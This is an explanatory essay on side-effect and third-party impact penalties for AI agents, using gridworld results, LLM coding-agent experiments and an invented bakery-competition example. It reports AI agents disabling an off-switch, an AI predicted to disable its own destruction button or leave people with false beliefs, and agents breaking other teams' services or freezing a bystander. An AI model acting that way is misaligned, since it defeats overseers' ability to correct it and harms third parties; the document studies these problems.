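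The difference matters in a third gridworld, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. Even then, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler measure therefore gave both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one and scored 0. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more, because a box in the corner makes many arrangements of the room impossible. With this measure, the agent scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

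A penalty that ignores increases leaves the agent free to improve things. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every difference can interfere with desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does.

### What the agent can still achieve

Turner and colleagues start by describing the relationship between an agent and its designer as a repeated game. The designer writes a reward function, sees what the agent does with it, and corrects it. A mistake in the first version does little lasting harm as long as the agent can still do what the corrected version rewards. Nobody knows the corrected version in advance, so attainable utility preservation protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of stand-ins, called *auxiliary reward functions*.

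The calculation uses Q-values. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the agent could expect under auxiliary reward *i* if it took action *a* now and then did whatever was best for *i*. It is the optimal value *V*\* with the first action fixed. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the agent's reward under attainable utility preservation is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

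*R* is the reward for the task. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects for each auxiliary reward, up or down, compared with doing nothing (the no-op). The denominator, called the scale, is the sum of those prospects under the no-op, and dividing by it makes the fraction independent of the rewards' units. The less the designer trusts *R*, the larger they make the weight λ. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 after a no-op, and an action changes them to 12 and 9. The changes add up to 3 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.10. The rise from 10 to 12 adds twice as much to the penalty as the fall from 10 to 9.

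Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, as well as less, because the designer must remain able to correct it. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will switch it off unless it disables the switch. A machine that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch improves the agent's prospects for nearly all of them. The penalty for doing so would be zero if only losses counted, but it is large when all changes count.

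Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small gridworlds. In each trial they generated 30 auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1, and set λ to 0.67. The agent got 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect built into that world, the researchers deducted 2 points, but the agent did not see the deduction. In the following results, a pass is the best available outcome.

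| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet reach person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
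| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, all changes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The agent in the last row could simulate nine steps ahead. A version that compared single steps, without a model of the world, failed the off-switch test. Shutdown was still two steps away, so the agent could wait one step and still disable the switch on the next, which made the difference between acting and waiting look tiny.

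The table is stronger evidence about design choices than about which of the two measures is better. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases. The more surprising result is that random goals worked at all. If an agent's prospects for different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that prospects for different goals rise and fall together, so that protecting a few arbitrary ones tends to protect the one that matters.

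The penalty weight λ has to stay within limits. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward. The fraction in the penalty then equals 1, and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. It still gains 0.33 by finishing its task when λ is 0.67, but it never finished with any λ above 1.

### Keeping future tasks possible

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues considered the earlier penalties somewhat ad hoc and looked for an assumption that a penalty could be derived from. They proposed that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same place. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for how well it could do a hypothetical next task, which is to bring about a state drawn at random from all those it might be assigned.

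On its own, this brings interference back, because a future task might involve the sushi. The remedy is to imagine a twin that follows the baseline policy, for example by doing nothing, while the agent works. The agent gets credit for a future task only if the twin could complete it too. Under the 2020 paper's precise definition, a penalty or extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if some policy would earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero. The paper proves that the twin removes this incentive when the outcome of every action is certain. In that setting, the method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

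In the sushi room, agents without the twin interfered once per episode and agents with it never did. Calculating the reward exactly also prevented all side effects in the vase and box rooms and in a puzzle with two boxes, but the calculation ran out of memory when the researchers added a third box. In the three-box puzzle, an agent that used a neural network to approximate the calculation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

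### Beyond the gridworlds

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than these rooms. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Patterns of cells in the game grow and die by simple rules, and the agent can wreck them just by walking past. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

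The results varied across the four tasks. In one, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. In another, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and a crude penalty on any difference from the starting picture did much better. In a third, the agent earned somewhat less reward and still caused 63% of the side effects. When the researchers raised λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

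Lindner and colleagues attribute that last result to a general cause. In a world where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, anything the agent does leads to a very different outcome from doing nothing. A strong penalty then keeps the agent from acting, while a weak one allows real damage. They also point out that impact can be neutral or good, and argue that a penalty needs some notion of value to distinguish such impact from harm.

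Progress since then has mostly been theoretical or has come from reusing parts of the method. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave the method a firmer theoretical basis but returned to two gridworlds for their tests, because SafeLife was too large for the exact calculations they needed. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, judges that such measures still apply only to relatively simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty of this form to language-model agents, but they replace the Q-values with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), an explicit side-effect penalty also reduced harm by such agents, partly by making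 them less cooperative. Calculating either of the original measures for a street of shops is therefore still a thought experiment, but it is useful because it shows whose losses the formulas include.

### The agent's own point of view

Both formulas take a maximum over the agent's policies. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how well the agent could get from one state to another, and *Q*ᵢ measures how well it could achieve an auxiliary goal. Neither formula includes what another person could reach or achieve.

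In the test with the pacing person, the agent removes the person from the grid if it touches them. An agent with the penalty avoids the person, but only because removing them would change which states the agent can bring about, just as wedging the crate in a corner would. The calculation does not include the person's goals. The sushi problem has the same source, since a person's dinner counts as a set of states that the agent can no longer reach.

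This was reasonable for the original purpose. If the designer is going to correct the agent, the agent's ability to carry out the correction needs protecting. The 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues proves a version of this: an agent that will learn its true objective later does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its own ability to pursue a range of objectives. The same paper warns that this balancing may be a bad idea where people share the environment, because the agent might protect its abilities by preventing people from correcting it. The SafeLife paper mentions that its method does not model other agents.

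Applying the two measures to the bakery requires a short inference. Suppose the description of the street records whether the baker's shop is busy or quiet, and the shop goes from busy to quiet after the AI opens next door. The AI could make it busy again by closing its own shop, so without discounting, the busy states remain fully reachable and relative reachability adds no penalty. With γᵣ = 0.99, and thirty steps for the customers to drift back, the reachability of her busy shop falls from 1 to about 0.74, which slightly increases the average reduction in reachability. This holds even though the AI will never close its shop, because the formula uses the best policy for reaching the state, not the policy the AI will follow. The baker can't close the AI's shop, so she may never be able to reach the same state herself.

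If she gives up, sells her ovens and leaves town, the AI may be unable to bring her shop back, and it would then incur a penalty. But the penalty would be the same if she had sold to the AI at a generous price and left happily, provided the same states were lost. It would be smaller for a rich AI than for a poor one, since a rich AI could afford to set her up in business again.

A defender of the agent's point of view could say that this is correct, because nothing final has happened if the AI can still restore her trade, and a designer who cares about her can order it to do so. That protects her only if someone gives the order, and the AI's owner, who wanted to sell bread, sees no mistake to correct.

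Attainable utility preservation does penalize the AI, but for the change in its own prospects rather than for the baker's loss. In the earlier example, the AI makes £400 a day while the baker loses £400. Money helps with most goals, so the profit improves how well the AI could do on the auxiliary rewards, and the penalty counts that improvement. Suppose, for simplicity, that the auxiliary rewards depend only on the AI's money. If the AI opened in a village that had no bakery and made the same £400, it would receive the same penalty, although nobody there had lost anything. If it stayed next to the baker and sold its loaves at cost, she would still lose her £400 a day, but the AI would receive no penalty.

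## How can a penalty count what other people lose?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation leave out the baker because every term in them describes what the AI can still do. The natural repair is a *third-party penalty*, an impact penalty that counts losses to anyone other than the AI and its user. Its designer must choose how to count those losses. Researchers have measured how much reward others can expect, how much their actions influence what happens next, and how many different goals they could attain. In one recent experiment, researchers instead took points away from AI agents when they broke something that others relied on.

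### Other people's expected reward

Empathic Q-learning, a method from 2019, has an agent estimate another agent's prospects by working out what reward it would get in the other's place. This works only if the two get at least some of the same rewards. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In its basic setting, one agent does its task alone and the others act after it has finished. The first agent doesn't know who the others will be or what they will want. It has a list of possible value functions and a probability *P*(*V*) for each. Each *V* may belong to one particular person, represent one guess about what a person wants, or combine the interests of several people.

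While it works, the agent receives only its own task reward *r*₁, multiplied by a number α₁. On the step that finishes the task, in state *s*′, it also receives a share of what it leaves to the others:

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's prospects, respectively. If either coefficient is 0, the agent ignores what it weights.

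This formula also rewards the agent for making other people better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues count only losses by replacing *V*(*s*′) with min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)), where *s*₀ is the starting state. If a person could expect 10 at the start, leaving her with 7 lowers the agent's reward by 3, before weighting, but leaving her with 15 gives the agent no more reward than leaving her with 10.

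Comparing with the starting state brings back the fault from the sushi room, because the agent is also penalized for declines it did not cause. The paper also describes a loophole in which the agent harms someone and then benefits her just enough to offset the harm. A more serious problem is that one entry can combine several people. If *V* adds one person's gain to another's loss, the gain offsets the loss before the formula takes the minimum. The losses-only version therefore protects individuals only if each of them has her own entry.

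Two other versions protect whoever does worst. One replaces the average with the lowest value on the list, which guards against rare disasters. The other gives each person their own coefficient and counts only the person with the lowest weighted prospects, an idea economists associate with John Rawls.

In one small example, an agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the others, who come in at different points and lose reward for each step they walk. An agent with the averaging formula carries the doll to a spot close to most of them. With the worst-case formula, the agent puts it where the furthest one has the shortest walk. With the losses-only formula, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would lengthen the walk for one of them. That one loser blocks a change that would have helped most of the others. (The agent itself gained nothing by moving the doll. If it had,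 a large enough gain could have paid for the loss.)

The main test used a simulated workshop called Craft-World. An agent makes a box by collecting wood and a hammer and taking them to a factory, which has only one key. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time. Each lost 1 point per step, and the second lost a further 100 if it could not finish. As both worked, the first agent received α₂ times the second agent's reward.

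With α₂ close to zero, the first agent left with the key, so it scored −24 and the other scored −123. Returning the key lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so it began to do so once α₂ passed 1/90. Above α₂ = 1, it let the other go first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8. The caring coefficient therefore sets how many points the agent will give up for each point the other gains, and above 1 the agent will give up points even when this does not raise their combined score. In an experiment where the agents took turns, high coefficients made the first agent carry in extra materials that the second could have fetched while losing the same number of points or fewer.

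The coefficients can also shift a burden onto a third party. In another grid, an agent's shortest route crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points when anyone walked through. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, and an unrelated agent then had to take the long way too.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not worked out how to obtain a realistic list of value functions. They also have no common scale for different people's rewards. If one person's reward runs from 0 to 1,000 and her neighbour's from 0 to 10, the sum mostly reflects hers, and correcting this with coefficients requires knowing how much each really cares. In the basic version, the agent is penalized for others' losses only when it finishes, so it can sometimes do better by never finishing. A bakery meant to stay open indefinitely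 never reaches that step, so a penalty for it would have to use the version that counts rewards as they come.

### Other people's control over what happens

A designer who can't find out what people want could instead measure how much those people control. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. It is based on mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a woman picks one of four doors at random. If each leads to a different room, her choice determines where she will be, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If somebody rebuilds the passages so that all four lead to the same room, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment falls to 0.

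Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use this to study an assistant (*A*) that serves one user while a bystander (*B*) is in the same space. The bystander's empowerment in state *s* is

$$E_B(s;\pi_A) = I\left(A^{B}_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\right)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the first term in the bracket is the bystander's next *H* actions, and *S*_H is the state after them. Adding up this quantity over an episode, with later steps discounted, gives a total *J*_B(π_A). Bystander disempowerment is the drop in that total when the trained assistant takes the place of a reference assistant:

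$$D_B = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

A reachability measure can miss a person's loss of influence. If someone else controls a lift, a passenger may still arrive at any floor, so every floor still counts as reachable, even though pressing the buttons herself no longer does anything. Yang and colleagues argue that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence in this way without changing a reachability measure.

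Their theorem describes when such losses build up. An assistant's action is a local trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. η is how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference does, and ε is the most empowerment the bystander can regain from everything else the assistant does. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. With η = 10, δ = 0.2 and ε = 1.5, for example, she loses at least 0.5. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, since it assumes the limit ε, which would be hard to establish in practice. It does show that the loss depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, not merely on whether it can.

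The experiments used 400 randomly generated 5×5 grids. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere whenever they reached them, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They did not use the bystander's empowerment in training, but measured it afterwards. The bystander had lost empowerment in the following shares of grids.

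| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the largest contrast. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already plans for a bystander who wanders at random, so it gains little from freezing anyone.

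These percentages come from artificial rooms in which every user starts where boxes can trap it, so the assistant has plenty to rearrange. The choice of reference also matters a great deal. These experiments compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. In one layout, the bystander begins trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box in place because freeing the bystander never helps the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment. Compared with a no-op, the trained assistant has taken nothing away. A penalty with a random reference would therefore punish an AI for failing to help strangers as well as for harming them.

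The estimates also cover only three steps ahead and assume that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random during those steps. They will reflect a box in the wrong place, but can hardly reflect how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move, even though the definition includes that response.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The objective weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues don't argue that equal weights are the right ones.

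### The number of goals people can attain

Control over outcomes is worth little to someone who doesn't want any of them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) therefore brought goals back into the measure, counting every goal a person might have without identifying which ones she actually has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revised the measure and derived most of its form from axioms.

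In the 2026 version, a goal *g* is a set of states in which the person would have what she wanted. The capability of person *h* to attain it is 1 if she is already there. Otherwise it is

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right]$$

or 0 if the process has ended without her getting there. This is the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. The average uses a model of how she would really behave if she had this goal, mistakes included, and it uses the policy that the AI will actually follow. Relative reachability gives an AI credit for being able to restore the baker's trade by closing its own shop, but here that counts for nothing if the AI will never do it.

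The next step combines her capabilities into her individual power, in bits:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

If she can choose among *k* goals and be sure of reaching the one she picks, her power is log₂ *k*. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. Suppose ζ = 2 and delay doesn't matter. A choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, lets her pick any one of the four and reach it with probability ½. Since 4 × (½)² = 1, her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

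The powers of different people then go into an aggregate:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Two of the axioms behind this formula concern fairness. Inequality aversion requires *P* to rise when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. The limited trade-off axiom requires that no gain to one person can make up for a large enough loss to another, equally powerful person. The parameter ξ controls how strong this protection is.

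If two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so *P* is 0. If one of them loses her bit, her term rises to 1. The sum then stays above 1 however powerful the other person becomes, so *P* cannot return to 0.

Her protection weakens as the number of winners grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* other people start with 1 bit each, their gains can never make up for her loss as long as *k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this covers only one winner, and two can outweigh her loss once each has more than 2 bits. Protecting her against gains by 200 people would require a ξ of about 7.7. The formula also gives much less protection to people who have many options left. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, with ξ = 1, taking one of many options from a person can be offset by giving two to somebody with equally many, or five to somebody with twice as many.

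Their AI treats a long-term version of *P*, which also counts later power and uncertainty, as an objective to raise rather than as a penalty. An AI with an impact penalty has no reason to help people outside its task, whereas this one has no other task and will look for ways to make people more powerful. Heitzig and Potham note that a designer could instead require that the measure not fall while the AI pursues another goal, but they warn that this rule might be impossible to satisfy.

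There is little evidence so far on how the measure weighs one person's loss against another's gain. The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in which a robot shared a small grid with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. With only one human, the experiment could not test how the measure handles conflicts between people. The 2026 paper analyses small models mathematically and predicts some welcome behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible act. But it also predicts that the AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and that it might leave people with false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals.

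### Points off for breaking other people's work

All these measures need a model of the world that predicts what people will be able to do. A cruder method, available for agents based on language models, is to tell the agents that they will lose points for harming others. *The Helpful Agent Problem* reports a test of this method. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared collection of code. Each can edit only the files it owns and must ask a reviewer for changes to anything else. When the reviewer stops responding, an agent that needs a change in the other's file can proceed only if the other makes the change without review, as a favour. Other teams' services depend on some of the same files, but those teams are absent and can't object.

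In a trap task, the obvious way to do a favour breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, but a more careful way helps just as much without breaking anything. In one case, an agent needed to handle larger pages of data. Without the penalty, its colleague raised the company-wide limit from 100 to 1,000, which affected every other service. With the penalty, the colleague added a separate setting and left the company-wide limit unchanged.

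As a penalty, both agents lost 10 points after each task for every failed test of the absent teams' services. They knew this rule in advance and saw a running record of their losses. They also earned 10 points for each test of their own work that passed. The researchers ran 200 trap tasks under each condition, using a single model. Without the penalty, agents did favours in 77.5% of the tasks, and 43.9% of those favours harmed an absent team. With the penalty, they did favours in 70.5% of the tasks, and 24.1% of those favours caused harm.

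In absolute numbers, harmful favours fell from about 68 to 34, and harmless ones rose from about 87 to 107. The agents did slightly fewer favours overall, but the larger change was towards safer ways of helping. Some harmless help also disappeared. Without the penalty, an agent in one task extended how long a single service kept its logs, which hurt nobody. With the penalty, the agent that owned the file said it had no objection to the change but never made it.

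It isn't clear that losing points was what reduced the harm. In other runs the researchers deducted nothing for harm but told the agents, before the next task, which tests had failed and who had edited the files that caused the failures. Harm fell to 25.5% of favours, and agents did favours in 82.5% of tasks. When the report also identified the exact edit that had caused the damage, harm fell to 20.7% of favours, and agents did favours in 87% of tasks. Agents under the penalty had also learned how many tests had failed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deduction from the effect of that information.

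### Whose goals count, and what can cancel a loss

The methods differ on three matters that decide how they would treat a competitor's loss.

| What the method counts | Whose goals count | How wealth and prices could enter | Can gains cancel losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' expected reward, added up | those of everyone on the list, by weight | through each person's reward | yes, one person's gain can cancel another's loss |
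| Others' expected reward, losses only | the same | the same | not between people with separate entries |
| A bystander's empowerment | nobody's; only influence counts | as features of the state | yes, if the objective adds people together |
| Aggregate human power | every goal each person might have | through the goals that money puts within reach | partly, and less easily if the loser is weak |
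| Failed tests | whatever the tests check | only if a test checks them | not between absent teams |

Even in the losses-only version, a large enough task reward for the AI can outweigh the penalty for harming others. An agent in the software experiment could still raise its total score by breaking one test and passing two. With any of these methods, the designer sets the weights that determine how much task reward outweighs a given loss to other people.

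The methods that avoid guessing what people want are also poor at distinguishing serious losses from trivial ones. The empowerment measure treats a prosperous shop and a failing shop as two different states. If the baker's choices still determine which of several poor outcomes she gets, she may keep most of her bits of empowerment. Aggregate human power handles money better, because a person with more money can usually attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest, though only in a footnote, that power might rise in proportion to money if people pay others to make choices for them. But how much power a loss removes depends on the list of goals. If the list contains ten goals that need a thriving bakery and a thousand that don't, losing the bakery barely lowers the baker's power.

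None of these experiments included buying or selling. The closest they came to competition over something scarce was a task in the software experiment where services shared a limited capacity for handling messages. One agent needed a larger share for its service. Its colleague first granted this without raising the total capacity, which reduced the capacity behind each unit of every service's share. With the penalty in force, the colleague raised the total from 1,200 to 1,680 messages a second, which kept each unit at 120.

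That solution was available because the total was only a number in a file, and nobody had to provide the extra machines. The researchers had also built a harmless alternative into every trap. They call a situation "conflicting" if every possible way of helping hurts someone else, and the experiment contained no such situations. Two bakeries that want the same customers are in a conflicting situation.

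## Would such a penalty catch lawful devaluation, and would it stop ordinary competition too?

The conflict between the two bakeries is easier to judge with numbers, so here is an invented example with two versions. Each figure is the difference, in units of money per month once the street has settled down, from a street where the AI never opened a bakery.

Case A is ordinary entry. The AI bakes good bread more cheaply than the baker can and sells it for less. Its owner gains 60. The baker stays open, but her income falls from 100 to 40. The people who buy bread on the street gain a total of 90.

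In case B, the AI sells below cost until the baker closes, and then charges more than she ever did. She finds a job that pays 40. The owner gains 60 after paying for the price war, and bread buyers lose 30. Competition law forbids some such pricing, so this case assumes that the pricing is lawful and that the AI never lies to anyone or touches anything the baker owns.

| | Owner | Baker | Customers | Everyone together |
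|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, ordinary entry | +60 | −60 | +90 | +90 |
| Case B, price war and then high prices | +60 | −60 | −30 | −30 |

A rights constraint allows both cases, so any protection has to come from the impact penalty. Anyone who accepts the usual reasons for letting people compete would want the penalty to allow case A and block case B, but the baker loses exactly 60 in each.

### Money in the description of the street

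A designer could try to protect the baker by calculating relative reachability with her actions in place of the AI's. Suppose the states describe only physical things, such as ovens, flour, loaves and people. After the AI opens, she can still light her ovens, bake 200 loaves and stack them in the window as quickly as before. She can reach every state she could reach before, so her measured loss is zero. The same is true in case B if she keeps her ovens in the closed shop.

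The baker can now do these things only at a loss. Krakovna and colleagues list as a limitation that their measure counts the time needed to reach a state but not the reward lost on the way, so a state one ruinous step away counts as easy to reach. They suggest adding a term for lost reward. In the baker's case, that term would have to account for the whole loss.

Now suppose the state includes her income, and the penalty covers ten goals that cost 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 a month. With an income of 100 she could afford any one of the ten, but with 40 she can afford only one of the four cheapest. If each goal counts as 1 when she can afford it and 0 when she can't, the average reduction is (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6.

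That figure depends heavily on which goals are listed. If the ten goals cost 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40, she can still afford them all, and the reduction is 0. If they cost 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100, she can no longer afford any of them, and the reduction is 1. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. This would help distinguish losing a home from losing a gym membership, but it would require feedback from the baker or people like her.

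Prices matter as much as incomes. The customers' incomes are the same in both cases, and only the price they pay for bread changes. If the state records everyone's money but not prices, it includes the baker's loss but not the customers' gain or loss, so the two cases look identical.

Even with prices included, a count of affordable goals can miss small changes. Suppose 300 customers, who each had 55 to spend, share the gain of 90 in case A equally. Each is better off by 0.3 but can still afford only the same five of the original ten goals, so the count shows no gain. If their budgets were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100, about nine of them could afford one more goal, and the total would be right. A count like this will usually register a large loss to one person, but it may not register a small gain to each of many people.

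A penalty can therefore catch lawful devaluation if its designer includes wealth and prices in the state and counts goals that cost about what the loser used to earn. From here on, we assume that the penalty measures every loss correctly in money, so that we can test what else it would catch.

### Searching for a weight

Suppose the AI opens the bakery if the owner's gain *G* is larger than the penalty β*L*, where *L* is the loss to others and β is a weight. If the penalty counts only the rival's loss, the AI's net reward is 60 − 60β in both cases, so no weight allows case A while blocking case B. For example, the reward is 6 at β = 0.9, and the AI opens the bakery in both cases, but at β = 1.1 the reward is −6 and it opens the bakery in neither.

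Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty using the example of a factory. An agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Mass is a poor measure of the damage because some waste is toxic and some, such as oxygen, is harmless. The penalty is missing information about toxicity, as it is about the customers on the baker's street.

The designer could add up the losses of everyone except the owner. The total is 60 in case A, where only the baker loses, and 90 in case B, where the customers lose 30 as well. The AI goes ahead in case A if β is below 60/60 = 1, and in case B if β is below 60/90 ≈ 0.67. With a weight between 0.67 and 1, it therefore goes ahead in case A but not in case B. For example, with β = 0.8, the net reward is 60 − 48 = 12 in case A and 60 − 72 = −12 in case B.

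In general, a weight that separates the two cases has to satisfy

$$\frac{G_B}{L_B} < \beta < \frac{G_A}{L_A}$$

Such a weight exists only if the harmful scheme earns its owner less per unit of loss than honest competition does, and markets don't guarantee that. Small changes to the example can shrink, shift or eliminate the range of such weights.

| Change to the example | Case A goes ahead if β is below | Case B goes ahead if β is below | Weights that separate them |
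|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 |
| In case B, a further price rise moves 30 from customers to the owner | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
| In case B, the baker finds a better job and loses only 30 | 1 | 1 | none |
| In case A, the owner cuts prices further and passes 30 of the gain to customers | 0.5 | 0.67 | none |
| The AI's costs fall by 40 in both cases | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.11 to 1.67 |

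With the price cut in case A, the owner now keeps 30, the customers gain 120, and the baker still loses 60. Because the penalty ignores the customers' gain, it blocks this more generous version of ordinary entry at a lower weight than the original. At a weight of 0.6, the AI would stay out of this honest trade but go ahead with the price war.

The fall in costs is the most worrying change in practice, because AI systems tend to become cheaper to run. Every penalty weight that worked before now allows both cases. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about a small simulated world in which a neural network can bring water to thirsty people or do a rewarded task of its own. A large enough fixed penalty for failing people can work if there is a ceiling on what the network can gain for itself. Without a ceiling, a large enough gain outweighs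 any fixed penalty. On the baker's street, the designer would need to know in advance a ceiling on the owner's gain per unit of loss.

Copying attainable utility preservation more closely makes the problem worse. That method penalizes increases as well as decreases in the agent's own prospects. If the penalty treats other people's prospects the same way, case A (ordinary entry) has an impact of 60 + 90 = 150 and case B (the price war) only 60 + 30 = 90. The AI then goes ahead in case A if β is below 0.4 and in case B if β is below 0.67. Any weight that blocks the price war therefore also blocks ordinary entry, and a weight of 0.5 blocks only ordinary entry.

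The usual methods of choosing a weight don't solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues, in their work on future tasks, use the highest β that still lets the agent complete its task. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest lowering the weight until the agent acts effectively. A designer who did this with case A would stop just below 1, which happens to block case B. But suppose the designer sets the weight on another street, where an honest bakery would earn its owner 30 and cost the baker there 60. The weight then has to be below 0.5 to allow that bakery, and on the first street the price war leaves the AI with at least 60 − 45 = 15.

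### Keeping other people's competitors out

The baseline so far has been a street where the AI never opened for business. If the baseline is the starting state instead, the AI is also penalized for losses it had no part in.

Suppose an AI manages deliveries on the street and sells no bread. A young woman wants to open a bakery in the empty shop, with the same results as in case A: she would gain 60, the established baker would lose 60 and customers would gain 90. With β = 0.8, the AI would be penalized 48 a month if she opened. It can avoid this penalty by renting the shop and leaving it empty, and it would be willing to pay nearly 48 a month in rent. Renting a shop violates nobody's rights, so a rights constraint wouldn't prevent it. The young woman loses her chance to open the bakery, and customers keep paying the old price.

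This is the same interference as in the sushi room, except that the AI is protecting a baker's income instead of sushi. It also meets the formal definition given by Krakovna and colleagues, because even with no task reward, the AI scores −48 a month for doing nothing and 0 for holding the lease. Businesses often try to keep newcomers out to protect their own profits, but this AI would do it to protect the profits of any established business whose income the penalty covered.

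Comparing with inaction from the start removes the incentive, because the young woman would have opened anyway. It even discourages the AI from renting the shop. Renting would leave her worse off by 60 and the customers by 90 than if the AI had done nothing, so the penalty would be 0.8 × 150 = 120.

A designer might go further and excuse the AI from all effects that other people cause. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post that introduced an early form of attainable utility preservation, points out that an agent penalized for all effects has an incentive to stop other people from causing them, while an agent excused from other people's effects has an incentive to get them to cause effects on its behalf. The AI could lend the young woman money, supply its recipes and forecasts, and take a share of her profits. She would then take the baker's customers, and the AI would not be penalized. Under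 the inaction baseline, her opening would count against the AI if she could not have opened without its help.

### Jobs, contracts and prizes

Economists call a good *rivalrous* if one person's use of it prevents or reduces another's. A customer's morning loaf is rivalrous for the two bakeries, since he will buy it from only one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's AI assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, which leaves colleagues fewer times to meet. The assistant may not know that anybody else wants the rooms. In one of their simulated grids, the scarce good was a single square. The assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode.

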